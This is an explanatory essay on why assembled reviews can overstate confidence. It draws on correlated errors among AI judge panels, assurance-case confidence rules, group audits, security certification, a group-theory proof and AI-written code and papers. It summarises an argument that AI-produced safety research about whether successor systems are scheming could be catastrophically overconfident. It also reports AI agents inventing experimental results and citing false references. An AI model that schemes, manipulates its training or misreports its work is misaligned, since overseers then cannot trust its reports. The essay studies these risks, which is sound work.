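The panel of nine models was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's result and the one predicted for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

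Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli estimates that panels of people had roughly twice as many effective votes as the AI panel.

All three studies used short questions with fixed answers, and stronger models have since appeared, so models' errors may overlap to a different degree when they review a long report. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, which is closer to that task, the AI systems together caught many more of the planted errors than the best one did alone. Using several models can help, but an official should not multiply their error rates as if the errors were independent.

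Forecasting resembles a safety assessment more closely, because both concern the future. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, which makes these figures less certain.

A different kind of evidence may help more than another AI judge. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven AI models judge whether computer programs were correct, then replaced one model's vote with the result of running part of each program's test suite. This did not measurably change the number of effective votes, but it raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points where the panel had split four to three. Accuracy could not change elsewhere, because one vote cannot overturn a larger majority.

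The remedy is limited because 370 of the panel's 569 errors were in cases with larger majorities. The partial tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the panel and 85.6% for the best combination. The comparison favours the partial tests, because the correct answers came from the full test suite. Still, it shows that giving good evidence one vote among seven can waste most of its value.

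### How correct studies can add up to a wrong assessment

Correlated errors could do the most damage when AI systems help to judge the safety of their successors. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents does research on whether the next generation is safe to deploy. Their argument has seven premises:

1. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, which is a probability that the next system is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
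2. Researchers cannot measure this directly, because giving a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm would be unacceptable. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how far the results carry over. Human judgement about such questions is systematically flawed.
3. The assessment will probably combine many uncertain results, and their errors will be correlated.
4. Someone who misjudges the correlation can reach an overconfident assessment even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty.
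5. AI authorship makes errors harder to spot and more correlated.
6. Developers cannot wait for experience to correct the assessment, because they may already have deployed a dangerous system by then.
7. Existing methods of training and overseeing AI agents do not reliably prevent these errors.

They conclude that an assessment could pass extensive human checks and still be catastrophically wrong, even if none of the AI agents that produced it tried to deceive anyone.

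Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each indicate the next AI system is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail together. The shared weakness could also come from the agents' training data, biases common to the human reviewers, or the methods a research field uses.

Comparing the papers in pairs may not reveal the connection. Suppose two studies each have a 50% chance of being misleading, independently of each other, and a third is misleading exactly when the first two are both misleading or both sound. Any two of the three are independent, but all three are misleading a quarter of the time, twice as often as three fully independent studies would be. Kohli's effective-votes formula would not detect this because it uses only correlations between pairs.

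Correlations can also appear suddenly. Many papers might assume that an AI system cannot manipulate its own training. If the next system learns to do so, all of those papers become unreliable at once.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for the fifth premise. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they don't. AI agents can make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a test file in a way that reveals to the tested system that it is being evaluated. Agents built from the same model share its blind spots. Agents can also produce so many papers that reviewers have to hurry and have more possible connections between papers to overlook. Finally, people may be unable to follow the agents' arguments. This is a more basic problem than an argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

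The seventh premise concerns two possible solutions. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to the harder one, but they would struggle to confirm that it had if they couldn't judge the harder task. They could instead divide the hard task into easier ones, as in debate, but someone would still have to combine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated.

### Objections and proposed remedies

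Human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes that their colleagues miss. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and argue only that AI authorship makes the problem worse. Kohli's comparison of human and AI panels supports their claim about correlation, but the panels classified sentences, which is very different from doing research. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much more correlated AI-written studies are, or how often safety assessments are overconfident as a result.

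Another objection is that science usually corrects itself. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an aether, until later experiments and theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues reply that self-correction depends on being able to make mistakes safely. They acknowledge that misbehaviour by current systems is often easy to catch, which weakens their reply for those systems. The reply matters more if future systems can do serious harm before anyone notices.

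An assessor could also rely on a few key papers instead of hundreds, which would make the connections easier to examine. But if an AI agent picks the papers, the assessor has to trust its choice. Dividing the task may also help if people can judge the smaller questions more reliably than the original one. How often they can is an open question, according to Bowkis and colleagues.

They suggest several remedies:

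- Researchers could map the dependencies between pieces of evidence in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked probabilities.
- They could test whether AI agents predict groups of related events correctly, using cases with known outcomes.
- One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them.
- An agent could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new papers for people to check. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers, and its success would measure how well they captured the research.

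Condensing the original papers would reduce the reading, but if they all share a false assumption, a condensed version that repeats it will predict their conclusions very well and so score highly. Planting errors in the papers has the same limits as planting them in any other document. A Bayesian network includes only the connections that someone has noticed, though drawing one may prompt people to look for more.

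### Putting numbers on a safety argument

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries have had to combine evidence for decades. They often present it as an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for its intended use, which is called a *safety case* when it concerns safety. A main claim, such as "the plant is safe", rests on subclaims, and the lowest subclaims rest on evidence such as test results. According to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

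Many researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in the main claim. An assessor typically gives each piece of evidence a number, and a formula carries the numbers up through the argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA. They varied the inventors' examples to see whether the results stayed plausible, and found counterexamples to nine of the techniques. For the other three, they found no worked example they could reproduce or usefully adapt.

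One counterexample involved a system with 21 hazards. With good evidence about every hazard, the technique gave a score of 0.801 for the claim that engineers had dealt with them all. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence about one hazard with strong evidence that engineers had not dealt with it. The score fell only to 0.765, and the argument still counted as acceptable, because the evidence about the other twenty hazards outweighed the evidence about that one.

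Next, they merged nineteen of the well-handled hazards into one. The score fell to 0.079 and the argument became unacceptable. The system and the evidence about it had not changed, so the result depended on how someone had chosen to divide the list.

A second technique calculated confidence in a system's safety from two inputs, confidence that the engineers had dealt with each listed hazard and confidence that the list was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. An official using this technique could be almost certain that the report had overlooked hazards such as flooding and still be 86% confident that the plant was safe.

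A third technique assessed the frequency of failures separately from their severity. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same set of frequencies and the same set of severities. In one, the worst failure was among the rarest, while in the other it was the most frequent. The second system carried at least 100,000 times the risk, but the technique could not distinguish them because its verdicts on frequency and severity, though each correct, did not record which frequency went with which severity.

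The evidence for the techniques was thin. To test one technique, its inventors ran an experiment with 31 master's students, but they also used the results to set the technique's parameters. To evaluate another technique, its inventors asked 21 safety experts whether they thought it would improve accuracy. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody had shown these techniques to be reliable enough for decisions about critical systems. They also warned that a precise number can make an assessment look more trustworthy than it is.

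### Assurance 2.0 and its first rules

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a newer framework in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It requires assessors to search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, and to resolve them before accepting the argument. Its original rules for calculating confidence were the two applied to the safety report. Multiplying the confidence in the subclaims gave 45%, and adding up the doubts gave 20%.

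Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied these rules to a fragment of an argument that an AI system could not give significant help to cyber attackers. The fragment had only seven components, but each needed about 99.3% confidence under either rule for its main claim to reach 95%. The researchers thought such confidence would be very hard to justify, especially for predictions about the future, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

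Barrett and colleagues also proposed obtaining the starting probabilities by adapting the Delphi method, a structured procedure for collecting expert estimates, to use language models in place of the experts. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce. However, if the models share errors in the way Kohli found, close agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it appears.

### Choosing a rule for each step

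In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend the two original rules for general use. Under either rule, confidence falls at every level of the argument, almost regardless of the argument. In the new method, the assessor chooses a rule for each step according to how the subclaims relate. The table applies their rules to three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

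| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% for the second if the first holds and 95% for the third if both hold | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
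| Separate shares of 50%, 30% and 20% | Take the weighted average | 86.5% |
| The strongest already covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 90% |
| Independent evidence for the same claim | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 99.7% |

The same three verdicts can therefore combine to anything from 55% to 99.7%, so a reader learns very little from a combined number without the rule that produced it.

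Averaging is correct here only when the subclaims cover separate cases and only one case can arise. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from hazard A alone, 30% from hazard B alone and 10% from everything else, and confidence in the protection against each is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average, 90.5%, estimates the chance that the protection will work in whichever case arises. It does not estimate the chance that all three protections work, which is what matters when the conclusion needs every chapter to be right.

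Bloomfield and Rushby reply directly to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first decide whether the argument is logically sound, and they calculate confidence only if it is. An argument would fail at the first stage if there were strong evidence that one of its 21 hazards was not controlled, so the evidence about the other twenty could not outweigh it. To account for an incomplete list of hazards, the method multiplies the result by confidence that the list is complete, so confidence in the plant is close to zero if confidence in the list is.

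This reply handles extreme cases well, but it depends heavily on the first stage. A subclaim that is 10% likely to be true would presumably fail, while forty subclaims, each 98% likely to be true, would presumably all pass. The method also does not address Graydon and Holloway's broader complaint that nobody has tested whether calculated confidence predicts how systems perform.

The rule for independent evidence needs care because the result also depends on how confident the assessor is that the evidence is independent. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% leaves a doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. They then suppose that the assessor is only 90% confident that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, and multiply 99.5%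 by 90% to get 89.5%.

Multiplying the 99.5% confidence from the two methods combined by the 90% chance that they are independent gives about 89.6%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding the second method appears to reduce confidence. The multiplication gives the results no weight if the methods are not independent, although the tests would still provide some evidence. If independence is the only doubt, a better estimate is at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

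For more complicated connections, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network. In their example, engineers use the same specification to derive a program and its *test oracle*, which decides whether each test result is correct. A mistake in the specification can therefore produce a faulty program and an oracle that approves it. The network links the program and the oracle to the specification, with a table of probabilities for each link.

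In the example, a faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time. If the engineers proceed only when they have high confidence that the specification is testable, the rate falls to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby say they invented the numbers, and they value such networks mainly for showing which assumptions matter most. Someone who knows the system has to draw the network, because the structure of the assurance case does not show which subclaims share a cause.

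None of this by itself narrows the range for the forty chapters. The conclusion depends on all of them, so without knowing how their errors are related, the official can still guarantee only 20%. To justify a higher figure, the official would have to find out which data, methods and assumptions the chapters share, and the forty approvals don't include that information.

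## Cases where the whole was trusted more than its parts allowed

Auditors, security laboratories, mathematicians and climate scientists have combined partial reviews for decades. Sometimes people relied on a conclusion about the whole that the reviews of the parts could not support. In other cases the conclusion held up better than those reviews gave reason to expect. AI-written code and papers provide a newer record that researchers can measure more easily.

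### Small errors across a corporate group

When a parent company publishes accounts that include its subsidiaries, a lead auditor gives one opinion on the whole group. Other firms often audit the subsidiaries, which auditors call components. A clean opinion means the auditor is reasonably sure the accounts contain no *material* misstatement, an error large enough to affect users' decisions. Auditors express this threshold, called *materiality*, as an amount of money.

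Suppose a group has ten subsidiaries of similar size and a materiality of €10 million. If the auditor of each subsidiary also uses €10 million, each can approve accounts that overstate profit by €9 million. The group's profit could then be overstated by €90 million, although no auditor has made a mistake. Auditors call this *aggregation risk*. The Journal of Accountancy explains that the more pieces auditors divide the accounts into, the more allowance they should make for errors that add up.

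The worst case is unlikely because overstatements in one subsidiary can cancel understatements in another, but the risk is still large. Suppose each auditor is 95% confident that any undetected error is smaller than €10 million in either direction, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve around zero. The chance that the group accounts are wrong by more than €10 million is then about 54%.

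To reduce that chance to 5%, the lead auditor has to set a lower threshold for each subsidiary, called *component materiality*. Under the same assumptions, it works out at

component materiality = *M*/√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*),

where *M* is the group's materiality, *n* is the number of subsidiaries and *r* is the correlation between the errors in any two of them.

| Correlation between errors | Threshold for each of ten subsidiaries |
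|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | €3.2 million |
| 0.3 | €1.6 million |
| 1 (all errors move together) | €1.0 million |

A bonus scheme that gives every manager a reason to overstate profit would make errors more correlated. A threshold of €1 million is safe in every row, but if the errors are independent, component auditors end up searching for errors less than a third of the size they need to find. A lead auditor who always assumes the worst therefore understates the assurance from the component audits, and the client pays for the extra work.

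According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Component Materiality for Group Audits* (2008), auditing standards and other professional materials offered little practical guidance on setting error thresholds for subsidiaries. The journal also published a model that starts by estimating how many subsidiaries could simultaneously contain an undetected error above their own threshold. If each of ten audits has an independent 5% chance of missing such an error, there is a 99% chance that no more than two subsidiaries contain one. The lead auditor can then plan for errors in two subsidiaries instead of ten. That reasoning fails if the subsidiaries share a faulty accounting system, because all ten could then be wrong together.

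Stewart and Kinney's *Group Audits, Group-Level Controls, and Component Materiality* (2013) proposed a more general model. The lead auditor supplies what they know about the group's structure and controls, and any constraints on individual subsidiaries, such as a local law that requires a full audit. The model uses Bayes' rule to update confidence with this information, then searches for the most efficient set of component thresholds that still gives the required confidence in the group accounts.

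In Stewart and Kinney's numerical examples, group-level controls and structured subgroups of subsidiaries were central to an efficient audit. Group-level controls can help because a head office that compares profit margins across all ten subsidiaries every month may notice an error that would look unremarkable to an auditor who sees only one subsidiary's accounts.

These models show that a gap is possible, but they do not establish how often lead auditors have approved accounts that small errors had made materially wrong. Practice does seem to have been loose. Stewart and Kinney noted that standards had begun to require component thresholds without saying how to calculate them, and that auditors used varying methods. ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, reports in *Scoping and materiality on group audits* that regulators around the world have publicly criticised group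 audits. It considers leaving out subsidiaries, or doing too little work on them, a much more serious risk than doing too much. Its training slides (2026) still warn of both mistakes, since high thresholds lead auditors to miss risks and low ones distract them from the real issues.

Dividing the work can also improve an audit. The Journal of Accountancy reports research in which auditors planned group audits better when they assessed risks separately instead of forming one overall impression. They gave more attention to risks that are hard to quantify, which auditors usually underweight. This evidence concerns only planning, so it doesn't show how well auditors combine the results afterwards.

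### Products built from certified parts

Security certification deals with the same problem by limiting what anyone may claim. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, independent laboratories evaluate products such as operating systems, databases and smart cards. A laboratory examines a product's design, tests it and looks for weaknesses. The certificate then states the level of attacker capability the product should resist, which can be Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High.

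Suppose a company installs a certified database on a certified operating system and wants a certificate for the combination. The two existing certificates are not enough, even if each is right about its own product. The laboratory that evaluated the database assumed that the operating system would protect the database's files and identify its users correctly. The laboratory that evaluated the operating system may have barely examined those functions because it concentrated on others.

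The standard therefore has separate *composed assurance packages* for such products, called CAP-A, CAP-B and CAP-C in order of increasing rigour. The evaluator has to compare what the database relies on with what the laboratory established about the operating system, test the two together and look for weaknesses in the combination. The comparison is much like matching what each chapter of the safety report relies on with what the other chapters provide.

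The most rigorous package supports only a claim of resistance to an Enhanced-Basic attacker, the second-lowest level, even if both components have certificates for resisting a High attacker. This is because the maker of the operating system may not share its detailed design with whoever evaluates the combination, and an evaluator with limited design information cannot search very thoroughly for weaknesses. According to the standard, the individual components may deserve much more assurance than the composed product.

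Makers of smart cards can get around the limit. A card combines a chip with software from another company, and the laboratory that evaluated the chip writes a report for the laboratory that evaluates the finished card. The report describes the attacks the first laboratory tried and what the software must do to keep the chip secure. The second laboratory can then test the card against High attackers, and many cards have certificates at that level.

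The limit on ordinary composed products is a cautious rule, not a finding about how often they fail, and it may well understate the security of some of them. Applied to the safety report, the rule suggests that forty approvals would support a stronger conclusion if each specialist also handed over the work behind their verdict, including their assumptions about other chapters.

### A proof with a missing case

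Mathematicians had no comparable rule when they put together the classification of finite simple groups. A group describes a kind of symmetry, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups are built out of simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers are built out of primes. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

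According to Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics*, the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups ran to between 10,000 and 15,000 pages, in about 500 articles by more than 100 people. Mathematicians could in principle check each article, but understanding the proof as a whole was difficult or impossible. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein presented a plan that divided the problem into cases and set out which ones existing papers covered and which were still open. He then assigned tasks and tracked progress, and his colleagues trusted him to know the state of the proof.

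Around 1980 group theorists agreed that the proof classifying all the finite simple groups was complete, and in 1983 Gorenstein announced the classification. But one case of the proof, the *quasithin* groups, was unfinished. Earlier work had covered only part of it and had never been published, and Gorenstein had been misinformed about its state. In 2004 Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of the missing case, which took 1,221 pages, roughly a tenth of the length of the proof up to then.

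The referees of the published articles could not have caught this gap, because the missing work was not in any article they received. Gorenstein's plan had an entry for the quasithin case, but the entry was based on a report that someone had dealt with it. If the proof had been written in Lean, the final theorem's list of axioms would have revealed the missing case.

For about twenty years, mathematicians used the classification of finite simple groups without a complete proof. In a 2004 article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher reports that they had used it to settle virtually all the major problems in finite group theory open before 1980. Researchers in other branches of mathematics relied on it too. He adds that people had found other gaps in the original proof and quickly closed most of them.

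### What a line-by-line check found

The 2004 repair did not remove every fault. In October 2026 the AI company Axiom released a Lean version of the entire proof, which its AI agents had written in 24 days under the direction of engineers and mathematicians. According to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, it has about 43.1 million lines, and Lean's kernel checked every logical step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions, but that the team also had to resolve 34 more substantial departures from the published record.

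The most serious error affected the unbalanced group theorem, which mathematicians use in proving that the list of simple groups is complete. John Walter's 1986 proof of the theorem relied on a claim that a certain operation, applied to a group in a particular family, always produces another group in that family. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), AI agents found a counterexample, the group PSL₂(49), for which the operation produces a group that the family explicitly excludes.

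Axiom's team consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the mathematicians behind the original classification. Together they worked out a different route based on an idea Solomon had published in 1976, and Axiom's system proved a new theorem to complete it. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) points out that the theorem and the classification that depends on it are both correct, and only the 1986 proof was flawed. Mathematicians also had a later, second-generation proof, which Axiom avoided because it would have brought in many additional results. The classification was therefore less exposed to Walter's mistake than the Lean project's starting point might suggest.

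This check comes close to a full count of the significant faults in one very large artefact. If all 34 were errors in different articles, they affected about 7% of the original 500. Since the proof needed every article, multiplying the articles' chances of being sound at that error rate would have given almost no chance that the whole proof was flawless. That would have been correct for the written proof but far too pessimistic as an estimate of whether the theorem was true, because mathematicians could repair all 34 faults.

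A conclusion can be true even when part of the argument for it is wrong, which matters for any calculation that treats every part as necessary. Mathematicians usually have several reasons to believe a theorem before they prove it, including worked examples and its fit with other results, so the theorem is often still true when its proof contains a mistake. Readers can't assume the same of a safety report, because if an engineer gets a failure rate wrong, there may be no second argument for the same conclusion.

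### A date that reviewers had questioned

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published a 938-page volume on the effects of climate change. According to one paragraph in its chapter on Asia, the likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 was very high if warming continued at its current rate. The glaciers are too large to melt that quickly.

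The chapter took the date from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article. A 1996 Russian study had projected that glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink drastically by 2350, so someone may have miscopied 2350 as 2035. The paragraph also contradicted itself, because its next sentence gave the area of ice that would be left in 2035.

The IPCC disowned the estimate in January 2010 and acknowledged that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. Later that year the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It found that reviewers had questioned the passage in draft and that the authors had not dealt properly with their comments. The council recommended that the IPCC's review editors, whose job was to make sure that authors considered every comment, use their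 authority more fully.

Reviewers had noticed something wrong, but nobody made sure that a doubt about one paragraph led to a change in the text, so the detection rate was not the main problem. Liu and colleagues' auditor had a similar weakness, since it flagged critical errors and still gave the packages good scores. An official who receives only the forty approvals could not tell whether a specialist had raised an objection that the authors ignored.

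This single incident is weak evidence about the rest of the assessment. The false date did not appear in the summary for policymakers, the part that governments read most closely. In 2010 the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency traced 32 of the summary's conclusions on regional effects back to the chapters behind them. It found no significant errors, although it thought the basis for some conclusions should have been explained more clearly. The InterAcademy Council also judged the IPCC's process successful overall.

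### Code that passes its tests

A software test checks only whether code behaves correctly in a particular case, but programmers often treat a full set of passes as evidence that the whole change is ready to use. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It gave 18 tasks from open-source projects to an AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests for 38% of the tasks, but none of the changes that passed was ready to add to the project without further work. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and code that would be hard to maintain.

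A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in 2026. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether to merge them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. This estimate allows for inconsistency among the maintainers, who accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

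The measured gap is large, but its significance depends on what someone takes the tests to mean. Passing them supports the claim that the code works in the tested cases. They were not designed to check whether another programmer could understand the code, so a maintainer who rejects code for being hard to understand has not found the tests to be wrong. Some of the rejected changes did fail at their main task or break other code, which is more troubling. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

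### Papers that reviewers read without the data

The gap can be more serious when reviewers read an account of the work but not the work itself. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three AI agents do research in 13 areas of computer science. Each agent completed three projects per area, choosing its own question, running experiments and writing a paper for each, which produced 117 papers.

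Every paper then went through three assessments. In the first, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer read only the manuscript. In the second, the three agents reviewed each paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results. The first two assessments scored papers on the 0 to 10 scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In the third, two of the researchers went through each paper and its files together to look for discrepancies.

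| Agent and model | Score from manuscript alone | Score with files | Papers that did not match their files | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Claude Code's papers looked competitive when judged on the manuscripts alone. Their average score fell between the same reviewer's averages for 100 human papers that ICLR had accepted (5.59) and 100 that it had rejected (5.34). But Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

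A paper counted as not matching its files if, for example, its numbers differed from the recorded results or it described a component missing from the code. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons it had never run. A false reference could be a source that did not exist or one with incorrect details. A reviewer can look up a reference without seeing the files, but cannot reliably detect an invented result by reading the manuscript, however carefully.

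The mismatches are firmer evidence than the lower scores in the second assessment, because a number in a paper either matches the results file or doesn't. The reviewers with access to the files were different AI systems with different instructions, and they may have given lower scores because they were stricter. Zhang and colleagues did not have them score human papers for comparison.

The manuscript-only reviewer was also a poor judge of human papers. Human reviewers scored the accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones, while the AI reviewer separated them by only 0.25 points. The researchers classed each of its reviews as positive or negative overall, and it favoured 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Some of the overstatement therefore came from the reviewer's poor judgement and would have remained even if every paper had matched its files.

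Polished writing seems to have inflated some of the scores. Manuscripts by Codex and Kimi Code scored higher in fields that need powerful graphics processors, such as computer vision, than in other fields. That advantage disappeared when reviewers could see the files. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agents could write more convincing papers in these well-established fields, but that the experiments were harder to run correctly.

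For Codex, though, the manuscript was a fairly good guide. Its scores fell by only 0.42 points, and 37 of its 39 papers matched their files. Many of its papers relied on experiments too small to support much of a conclusion, but Codex often acknowledged this by calling them pilot studies. The average mismatch rate across the three agents would be of little use to someone reviewing a paper by any one of them, and newer models may behave differently from all three.

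An official reviewing the safety report faces the same uncertainty. A specialist who reads only chapter 12 can judge whether its failure rate is plausible and its method looks sound, but not whether the rate matches the test records. That depends on the people who wrote the chapter, and the official cannot infer it from the specialist's approval of the text.

### How far the cases support a general claim

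These examples do not show how often combined assessments go wrong. The quasithin gap and the glacier date are well known because someone discovered them. Unnoticed overstatements leave no record, and neither do most assessments that held up. The two METR studies and the study of AI-written papers count failures against a known total, but they cover a few older models and particular kinds of work.

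Rechecks of a whole artefact, or of a defined set of its conclusions, had more favourable results. Lean's kernel confirmed the classification theorem, and the Dutch agency found the IPCC's regional conclusions well founded. In both cases, large communities of experts had spent years on the subject and had many chances to correct one another, so these results are weak evidence about a safety report that forty specialists each read once.

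These examples show that a whole document can lack adequate support even when the verdict on each part is correct. Every component auditor can be right about a subsidiary while the group accounts are materially wrong, and sound articles could not make up for a case that nobody had finished. The glacier error is different because the paragraph itself was wrong and its authors failed to act on the reviewers' doubts. Asking specialists to check the connections between parts would help with a missing case, but it would not have made the authors act on those doubts.

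A conclusion can also be true even when confidence in it is overstated. For two decades mathematicians were more confident in the classification of finite simple groups than its proof justified, and the theorem turned out to be true. Waiting for the missing 1,221 pages of proof endangered nobody, whereas an official who approves an unsafe plant may learn of the mistake only through an accident.

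## Stating what was not reviewed

An official can avoid overstating a review by publishing what it left out. This takes care, because "no faults found" can describe four different situations, which the table shows for the failure rate in chapter 12 of the safety report.

| State | What happened | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and sound | A specialist compared the rate with the test records, and they matched. | The rate is probably right, though specialists miss errors. |
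| Checked and undecided | The specialist asked for the test records, but half were missing. | An expert tried to check the rate and could not tell. |
| Sampled | The specialist checked 10 of the chapter's 50 claims at random, and the rate was not among them. | The chapter probably contains few false claims, but this could be one of them. |
| Not examined | Nobody opened the chapter. | Nothing. |

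An unexamined chapter and an undecided claim call for different next steps. Someone has to read the chapter, but another reading won't settle the claim if the records needed to decide it are still missing.

A form that offers only "pass" and "fail" forces reviewers to choose one even for items they haven't examined or decided on. In Akinwande and colleagues' paper, overloaded AI judges mostly marked the criteria they had not checked as "fail". A human reviewer under pressure to finish may be more likely to mark them as "pass".

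### What auditors write when evidence is missing

Financial auditors have standard wording for gaps in their evidence. If a fire destroys a company's stock records, for example, the auditor faces a *scope limitation*. The wording depends on whether the possible error is material and whether it is *pervasive*, meaning that it affects much of the accounts or something fundamental to them. International standards set out four outcomes:

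| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor who gives a qualified opinion approves the accounts "except for" a particular matter, while one who issues a disclaimer gives no opinion. A qualified opinion can result from either a known error or missing evidence, so readers have to look at the auditor's explanation to find out which. Sampling gets no special label, because auditors sample almost everything.

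An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not approve individual parts of them in the same report, because readers could take that as approval of the rest. The auditor must also describe any misstatements they found, so that the disclaimer doesn't hide them.

The US securities regulator generally does not accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor qualified the opinion because of a scope limitation. This gives the company a strong reason to supply the missing evidence. An official could similarly refuse to accept the safety report until the operator produces the test records for chapter 12.

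### Work that someone else checked

A lead auditor must also decide what to tell readers about subsidiaries that other firms audited. The US standard AS 1206 lets the lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm. If it does, its report must state how much of the group the other firm audited, for example 20% of total revenue. This disclosure does not make the opinion a qualified one.

The international auditing standard, ISA 600, makes the lead auditor responsible for the whole opinion. The audit report must not mention other firms that did part of the audit unless the law requires it. If it does mention them, it must make clear that this does not reduce the lead auditor's responsibility.

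Dividing responsibility shows readers more clearly who did the work, and it is useful when the lead auditor cannot properly supervise the other firm. But a reader who learns that another firm audited 20% of revenue still doesn't know how well it did so. Under ISA 600, one firm is responsible for the whole opinion, so it has more reason to examine the other firms' work, but the reader cannot see how much of the opinion depends on that work.

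An organiser can take responsibility and also disclose who did the work. A US lead auditor that takes responsibility for the whole audit of a listed company must still file a public form naming the other firms that did at least 5% of the hours. Similarly, the official could take responsibility for the final decision on the safety report and list the specialist who read each chapter.

### Marking gaps in arguments and code

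Engineers often draw an assurance case as a diagram in *Goal Structuring Notation*, with claims in boxes and lines leading down to the evidence. A small hollow diamond under a claim means nobody has developed the argument for it yet. If the safety report's claim about flooding had a diamond, a reader could see at once that its support was missing.

The diamond shows only that an argument is unfinished, so it doesn't distinguish a finished argument that an expert has checked from one that nobody has read. The notation also doesn't mark the claims that depend on the unfinished one, so a summary that copies only the top of the diagram will omit the warning. In Lean, by contrast, a theorem inherits any `sorry` in the proofs it depends on.

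Mozilla's tool cargo-vet keeps a similar record for software written in the language Rust. Most Rust programs use many packages by outside authors, and few teams have read them all. When a team sets up cargo-vet, the tool puts every unreviewed package already in use on a list of *exemptions*. After that, the tool's check fails if someone adds a package or a new version that has neither a review nor an exemption. The team can review the old packages gradually, and can use reviews from other organisations it trusts.

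An exemption lets the team use a package without claiming that anyone has found it safe. The list makes this clear, but the overall result can still mislead, because a project with three reviewed packages and 300 exempted ones passes the check. The tool prints the number of exemptions next to the result, but readers won't see it if someone reports only that the check passed.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

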